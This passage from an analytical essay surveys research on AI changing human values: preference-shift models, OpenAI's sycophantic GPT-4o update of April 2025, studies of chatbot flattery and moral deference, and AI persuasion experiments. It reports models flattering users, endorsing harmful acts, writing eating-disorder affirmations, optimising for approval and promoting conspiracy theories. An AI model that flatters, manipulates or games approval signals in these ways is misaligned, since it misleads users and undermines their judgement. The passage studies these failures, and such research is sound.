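The six notions that can choose reading are worse than this example suggests. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it if left alone. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet, but he comes to hate it and scores every further step at −10. So an assistant can change a person's preferences drastically while serving only the ones he started with. Natural-shifts reward produces the same result, because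 Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

Privileged reward resembles idealising subjectivism, because the chosen preferences could be those a person would have after ideal reflection. Carroll and colleagues do not object to this if someone can find preferences that lead to good behaviour. They doubt that anyone can, because a perfectly informed and impartial version of a person is never available to give feedback. Even the right choice of preferences might not stop the assistant from changing the person, as Derek's case shows.

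Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. From the allowed policies, it selects one for which any alternative that scores higher under one of those functions scores lower under another. This works for clickbait, where it recommends ordinary news. For Bob and Derek it recommends doing nothing, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that it would often recommend inaction in real situations.

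The definition is also awkward because it requires the user's consent in every cognitive state that the assistant could bring about, so the more persuasive the assistant is, the more possible versions of the user must consent. If the assistant could turn Bob into a fanatic who despises paying tax, that version of Bob would have to consent before the assistant could help the actual Bob with his tax return.

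These small examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people regularly help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### The same numbers in a music lesson

Suppose a boy values an evening of computer games at 1 and an evening of piano practice at 0.5. After one evening of practice with an inspiring music teacher, he values practice at 3. Ten evenings of practice, including that first one, score 27.5 by the preferences he holds each evening, 5 by his original preferences and 30 by his final ones. These numbers are the same as those for the feed, but most people would thank the teacher.

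A rule based only on these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. A ban on all influence would stop the feed, but it would also forbid education, since teachers are supposed to change what their pupils care about. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch when an AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She objects at first but wants the nudges once she has more energy. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people would want the assistant to act in her case and not in his. Carroll and colleagues still worry that nudging Diana may be paternalistic.

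The important differences seem to be in how the change happens. The teacher works openly, the boy can argue with her or give up, and he gains an ability that lets him judge music better. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. This is sensible, but it requires a way to tell the two apart. Designers could add facts about honesty and consent to the model, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their result depends partly on leaving such facts out. But they doubt that designers could ever get all the relevant facts from people and include them.

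### The values people would have had without AI

Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both rely on the values people would have had without the AI. This standard is attractive because it lets people's values keep changing and doesn't require anyone to say which values are correct. Researchers can estimate those values for one product over a short period by comparing its users with similar people who don't have it.

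Carroll and colleagues first have to decide what "without the AI" means. A recommender has to show something, so in the clickbait example they treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, is the commenter on Dai's post who warned that these values would become ever harder to work out, and he has explained why at greater length. He sees the standard's appeal, since people who want their values to guide AI shouldn't build AI that distorts those values. But once AI has reshaped a whole culture, nobody can survey the people who would have lived in the culture without its influence. People in a world that banned AI would probably be unusually worried about catastrophe, so their values would differ for that reason too. Imagining a world where AI exists but affects nobody's values is no easier, since even chess programs have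 changed how people think about chess. Small differences between cultures can also grow, and past a certain point even a very capable AI could predict only a wide range of values people might have had.

One response is to use the values people held just before superintelligence arrived, which would at least be well documented. Dearnaley replies that those people would have little or no experience of later technologies, so their opinions about copied minds, for example, would be naive. Averaging values over a longer period would slow any drift but not stop it.

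His objection is much stronger over decades than over weeks. Researchers could find out whether a feed changed what a thousand users wanted last month, but not how AI has changed what a woman of forty wants if she had AI tutors as a child, met her husband through an AI matchmaker and has never worked without an assistant. They couldn't compare her with a version of herself who grew up without AI, and perhaps not even with a similar person who did. Any catastrophe from corrupted values would probably develop over decades, the timescale on which the standard is least reliable.

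Even a perfect answer might be a poor guide, because someone might have joined a cult without AI, and an assistant bound by this standard would have to respect the values he would have acquired there. Williams's argument against protecting present values also counts against keeping people on their natural course. The comparison can help researchers detect influence, but they need another way to judge whether the influence was bad.

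Dearnaley also considers a more modest rule forbidding influence that visibly damages people, for example by lying to them or terrifying them. This rule needs no alternative history, but it allows a lot of gentle influence, such as the assistant's effect on the man who quarrelled with his sister.

### Limits on influence and the danger of holding people back

Kanwal and Tran extend Carroll's model on the assumption that AI will inevitably influence preferences. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. In their model, the assistant tries to improve the user's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit, "inner coherence", caps the total conflict between the layers over time.

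This could distinguish the feed from the piano. If the user craves the feed but still wants to be someone who reads, the layers conflict and the assistant has to hold back. The boy's enjoyment of practice might fit well with the person he wants to become. But an assistant that changed every layer together would leave no conflict to detect. Another condition, "reflective endorsement", requires the person to approve of what happened, judging by her preferences at the end. The feed would pass easily, since it scores 30 by her final preferences. Kanwal and Tran's further requirements about manipulation and accurate beliefs would have to prevent that, and they face the same difficulty of distinguishing good influence from bad.

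An assistant can also do harm by keeping people as they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant builds a picture of its user from her past values and pulls her towards that picture, while experience pulls her towards the values that suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed, a single user ends up behind them by

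lag = speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she learns from experience. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures influence on the user. With their default settings, the lag is 0.08 with the assistant and 0.04 without it. They prove that the combined error of user and assistant rises with every increase in α.

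The user may not notice, because in the model she trusts the assistant as long as its picture matches her values, even if neither fits the world any longer. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people under a weak pull recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

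In the model, the values that fit current conditions are the ones that serve people best. But in a society growing crueller, the same lag would protect people, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Their main remedy is an assistant that adapts faster. If it updated completely at every step, the lag would fall from 0.08 to 0.044. In the reading example, however, an assistant that adopted its user's new preferences so quickly would have no reason to stop serving the feed once she had tried it.

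## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and later studies of flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later, it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

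About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of how it had unintentionally trained the chatbot to flatter people.

### How the thumbs-up button entered the training

After a model's initial training, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its responses and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data.

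Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To see how that could happen with some invented scores, suppose a man asks whether his business plan is good. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal makes up a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, even though the honest reply still leads by two points on the main signal.

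Neither account gives the actual weights or describes an experiment that isolated the effect of each change, so the thumbs signal is the most likely cause but remains unproven. Trying it was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some of the experts who try each new model by hand felt that this one was slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A small group of ChatGPT users then tried the update and seemed to like it.

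OpenAI gave more weight to its users' approval than to its testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had also helped to train the model, so using it to check whether the training had worked was unlikely to catch a model that had become too good at winning approval.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

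OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when users like the model. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, published earlier the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because in the model by Carroll and colleagues a longer planning horizon can strengthen the incentive to change what people want. OpenAI also said it would let users choose between several default personalities, which would help people who dislike flattery but could also let those who enjoy it keep it.

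### How often models take the user's side

The April update was one version of one model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examined eleven models and then tested how flattery affects people. The study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models, which include GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so their results describe an earlier generation of AI.

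The researchers measured how often a model endorsed something the user had done or was planning to do. They counted only responses that clearly took a side:

endorsement rate = endorsing responses / (endorsing responses + disapproving responses).

The researchers first used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. These people endorsed the asker's actions in 39 per cent of cases, and the article gives the models' average rate as 48 per cent higher. Its chart shows the differences in percentage points, and The Decoder reads the figure the same way, so the models appear to have endorsed the user about 87 per cent of the time, rather than the 58 per cent that a relative increase would give. The rate ranged from 77 per cent for the least flattering model to 94 per cent for the most flattering.

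Cheng and colleagues then tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The researchers had told the models to give only a verdict, so guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent. The models clearly excused many people whom the forum had blamed, but to tell flattery from poor judgement one would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom the forum had cleared.

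The last collection contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time, with no human rate for comparison.

Cheng and colleagues left a large share of the responses out of these calculations. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice responses took a clear side, and only 1,432 of the responses about harmful acts did. The rest were neutral or irrelevant, or only implied agreement, for instance by helping with a plan without commenting on it. When the researchers counted these responses in other ways, they still found that models endorsed users much more than people did. The gap therefore seems real, although its size depends on how these responses are counted.

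### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the person whose place they took, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

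Afterwards, participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares the ratings of participants given the flattering AI with those of participants given the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling right | Difference in willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
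| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had used the critical AI, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had used the flattering one. Neither a friendlier style nor telling participants that a human had written the response changed the effects on their judgement. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected.

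The second experiment reused the machine-like responses from the first with new participants, so it is a partial replication. The effect was in the same direction but somewhat smaller. But the same team ran both experiments and used the same four disputes.

A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral comparison. The published differences and percentages imply that flattered participants rated their own rightness between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments, while criticised participants' ratings varied more, at roughly 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. If people who had consulted no one would have rated themselves at 5, flattery barely changed the ratings and criticism caused most of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this omission and explain that people often took "neutral" responses as agreement.

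Even on that reading, someone who asks a flatterer for advice would miss the correction that a more critical adviser might have given. The flattering responses were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. The man who quarrelled with his sister had the same problem, since his assistant had only his side of the story.

In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the right, so it is unclear whether the participants needed correcting. A woman who had behaved well could still have talked to the AI that called her actions unacceptable, and persuading her to apologise would have been no improvement. The imagined disputes can be judged against the forum's verdicts, though these may reflect the norms of a particular group. Cheng and colleagues checked the verdicts against the judgements of other online workers.

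Participants rated the flattering AI's responses 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted it more. In the live chat they were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

These findings show that a short conversation can affect how people judge a single conflict and what they intend to do about it, but not that it changes their values. Someone can become too sure that he was right about a wedding invitation and still care about fairness as much as before. The researchers also measured the effect immediately after the conversation, so it might have faded by the next morning or grown with daily use.

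### Moral verdicts in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such conversations occur in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and had AI models read them to protect privacy. A small model removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these on several scales as none, mild, moderate or severe.

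One scale concerns "value judgment distortion", in which a person makes value judgments that are not true to her own values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but a discussion with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs should come first. The other two scales cover false beliefs about reality and actions that don't fit a person's values.

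This is close to value corruption but emphasizes authenticity more. Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover their own values, so even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering its user if it substitutes its own judgement for theirs. A moral realist might reply that some people's authentic values are terrible and that those people would do well to adopt better ones.

Because a transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, the researchers graded the potential for distortion, largely by how far people handed their moral judgement to Claude. Occasionally asking for its opinion counts as mild. Regularly treating it as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person", counts as moderate. In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement and might say, "I only trust your ethical guidance."

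According to The Decoder, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorting value judgements, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting value judgements. If those were all the cases in the sample, the combined rate was about 1 in 190.

These rates are low, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 48,000 a day with severe potential for value judgement distortion. The risk also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

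Users typically described a partner, relative or colleague and asked Claude who was in the wrong. In the severe cases about romance, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from a relationship. People almost always asked for these judgments and seldom disputed them.

The severe rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's grades against one person's grades for 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. That is respectable agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to detect the small error rates that matter for rare events. If Claude wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-fifths of the severe cases of value judgement distortion potential. The small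 model that did the first sorting also made the opposite error, discarding about 12 per cent of the moderate and severe cases in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

### From potential to observed harm

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it at once, and some told Claude, "It wasn't me."

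The researchers detected no case of actual value judgement distortion, but they could have detected one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A woman who ended a relationship on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later wouldn't appear in the data. Nor would someone who had adopted Claude's moral views so completely that they had no regrets, which is the kind of change that people worried about value corruption fear most. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs likewise went on believing them.

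So the search provides very little evidence either way about whether Claude changed anyone's values. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years, ideally with a comparison group, and ask what they think of their earlier choices. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies across many conversations and randomised trials.

### Ratings and the rise during 2025

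Anthropic stores conversations for longer when users have rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were above average if the user had adopted false beliefs but well below average if the user had taken actions that didn't fit their values, presumably because the latter users had noticed that something was wrong. The study also reports low ratings for actual value judgement distortion, but this result deserves little weight because the researchers had no confirmed case on which to check that measurement.

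The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a more sudden jump. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of it either, since the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects.

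Changes in who gives feedback might explain much of the trend. As models make fewer basic mistakes, such as broken spreadsheet formulas, people have less reason to press thumbs-down on them, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but weak evidence that the models themselves became worse.

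### Is flattery just a fault in training?

Someone could accept all these findings but deny that they involve aligned AI. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the April update failed to do what the company wanted, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Cheng and colleagues could make GPT-4o flattering or critical by changing its instructions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that their responses look better without being better. This is the search for human error that Wei Dai described, but it is also a fairly ordinary engineering fault of a kind that engineers can correct.

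Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on how easy the correction is. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over someone's judgement, and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A preference model, which predicts which responses people will favour, then picked the best ones. Anthropic had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses. The rate of disempowering responses barely changed as the preference model chose from more candidates, which suggests that it selected neither for nor against them to any great extent. Less disempowering responses were often available, so a different training signal could have selected them, but the standard one didn't reliably do so.

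The reply to the objection is that users wanted the flattery. People who tried OpenAI's update before its launch approved of it, Cheng's participants preferred the flattering AI, and Claude's users more often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their judgement. An AI can be intent-aligned with its users or with its operators, and in April 2025 the two groups seem to have wanted different things. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* about Cheng's article, treats the problem as a central tension in AI alignment.

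But people can like a response they didn't ask for. The participants who called the flattering AI fair and objective probably wanted an honest opinion and thought they were getting one. If so, the AI failed to do what they wanted, and their approval shows only that they didn't notice. This part of the evidence supports the objection. The reply is more convincing for someone who knowingly chooses an assistant because it will always take his side, but neither study measured how many people would do that.

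A correctable fault can also last a long time if customers reward it. OpenAI launched its update despite its testers' doubts because users liked it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. The April episode is partly evidence against their conclusion about market forces, because users complained about the new version and OpenAI removed it. But crude flattery is easy to recognise, and commercial pressure may do much less to reduce flattery that people mistake for fairness.

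The objection is weakest for conversations in which people handed over their moral judgement. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her partner is treating her badly and whether she should leave him, and Claude says yes to both. She wanted a verdict and got one, so the assistant was intent-aligned. It may not have flattered her, since she might have hoped to hear the opposite. Removing sycophancy would not prevent this, and could even make people more willing to defer, because an adviser who sometimes disagrees with them seems more trustworthy. These conversations most closely match Dai's worry about helpful AI, but they are also the ones in which Sharma and colleagues detected no actual harm.

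## Experiments on how far AI arguments change people's minds

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, but an AI assistant can also argue them out of it. One of Dai's fears in 2018 was that AI could produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Most experiments on AI persuasion since then have dealt with politics or factual beliefs, but they are still relevant to Dai's fear because several tested whether an argument has to be true to change people's minds.

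### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

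The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the policies and could spend about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to supply plenty of information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
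| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They did about one point better afterwards, which could be chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

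In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it won by making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. So these experiments show no sign of a single irresistible argument.

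The experiments also favored AI in some ways. All the conversations were in text, between strangers, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers. A friend or a canvasser at the door might be more persuasive.

### More claims, but less accurate ones

Some of the same researchers had already studied what makes a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, covering 707 political issues. Using ten times as much computing power in training made a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

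Instructions and later training mattered more. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Telling a model to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

One of the training methods closely resembles the search that Dai worried about. The researchers used about 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely available models about 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

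Other changes reduced accuracy more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Only 62 per cent of the newer version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. An AI did most of the fact-checking, though its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all the models, 81 per cent of claims were accurate.

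The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not make the arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims. In the contest with the debaters, participants did very little to filter out falsehoods. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of mind, and participants' suspicions that their partner was lying bore almost no relation to how much of what they read was false.

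### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known evidence that AI persuasion can help people. Short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, with no significant change in the effect two months later, according to the summary by Landes, Francis and Everett in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026). Costello and other co-authors have since studied theories about current events in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026).

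The 2024 experiment left open whether AI was good at correcting people or just at persuading them. To find out, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). An AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference was not statistically significant. The standard version gave similar results. People rated the AI's arguments more highly when it promoted the theory, perhaps because it was supporting a suspicion they already had.

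On average, then, truth gave the AI no advantage in changing beliefs. But 16 per cent of people who heard the case against the theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The case against it also had a much greater effect on what people said they would post online. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

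Developers can also make AI better at debunking false claims than at promoting them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly less effective at debunking them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

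This is good news about factual beliefs, but it may not carry over to ethics. Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief by about 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts that gave a false impression. A wrong moral argument might contain no factual errors for a fact-checker to remove.

### Changing moral judgements

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The other was utilitarian, meaning it favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, alone.

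Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and by 0.98 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later these gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still clear. A moral realist who believes one of the two theories is correct would have to say that one chatbot taught its users something, the other misled them, and both were about equally effective.

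The participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their answers without changing their principles. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly addresses this by having participants discuss the dilemmas and then rate eleven policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on subjects such as abortion, euthanasia and gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot seems to have lowered agreement with ten of them by making people more attached to rules, though this relies on a statistical model of how the influence worked. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of them.

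A smaller experiment supports the claim that such changes can last, but it has a serious weakness. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then talked to a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower high ratings and raise low ones. The ratings moved as intended and had not moved back two weeks later.

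However, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat a task, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation. Their control conversations alone can't rule it out, because they covered both high and low ratings, whose opposite drifts would have cancelled out in the average.

AI advice may change people's minds about as much without an argument as with one. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used a version of the trolley problem in which saving five people means pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. They showed 1,269 people advice for or against pushing him. When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70 per cent of those it advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27 per cent of those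 it advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent.

Landes and colleagues found something similar with everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. An AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People apparently considered only whether the advice seemed good enough.

If that is right, Dai's fear needs adjusting. People who are torn may accept a confident answer to escape a painful choice, so an AI may not need a brilliant wrong argument to sway them. The effect may be weaker on people with firm convictions, who have less reason to take the first answer they get. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave 165 people answers that contradicted generally accepted moral norms. When it explained its choices, it swayed them about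 as much as a human majority did.

### Does it help to know that the adviser is an AI?

Krügel and colleagues tested whether people are influenced less when told the source is an AI, which neither Lyu's team nor Teng's did. They attributed the same advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser and found no significant difference in its effect. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people said they trusted human advisers more but were equally persuaded by AI. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covered 6,896 people in twelve countries, also found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved towards the AI advisers' advice.

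In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), political messages changed people's views on policies by 9.74 points on average. Labelling them as AI-written also made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed the labels. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings about flattery affected what people thought of the AI more than they affected its influence.

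Some evidence points the other way. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 53.7 per cent of dilemmas when they didn't know the source and in 47 per cent when they did. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also report that people were systematically biased against AI when judging justifications for moral and other choices. But most of this evidence concerns what people think of the advice, and people can rate an AI's advice lower and still follow it. Disclosure is therefore probably a weak defence, though it may have other benefits.

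### How long the changes last

The follow-up studies give very different answers, partly because they waited for different lengths of time.

| What changed | Delay | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in conspiracy theories (2024 experiment) | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Views on British policies (2025 study) | 1 month | 36 to 42% of the effect |
| Views on British policies (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | About 14% of the effect |
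| Gifts to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| Weight given to rules in moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | About 59% of the gap between groups |
| Weight given to consequences in moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | About 74% of the gap between groups |

The longest follow-up is the most reassuring. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again and found that the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The moral experiments followed participants for no more than two weeks, so their effects could also have faded later.

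But the remaining 1.9 points came from one conversation of about 15 minutes, or a few at most. Someone who asks an assistant for advice every day might be influenced in the same way again before the earlier effect wears off. The follow-ups didn't test this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

### What a test of unintended persuasion would need

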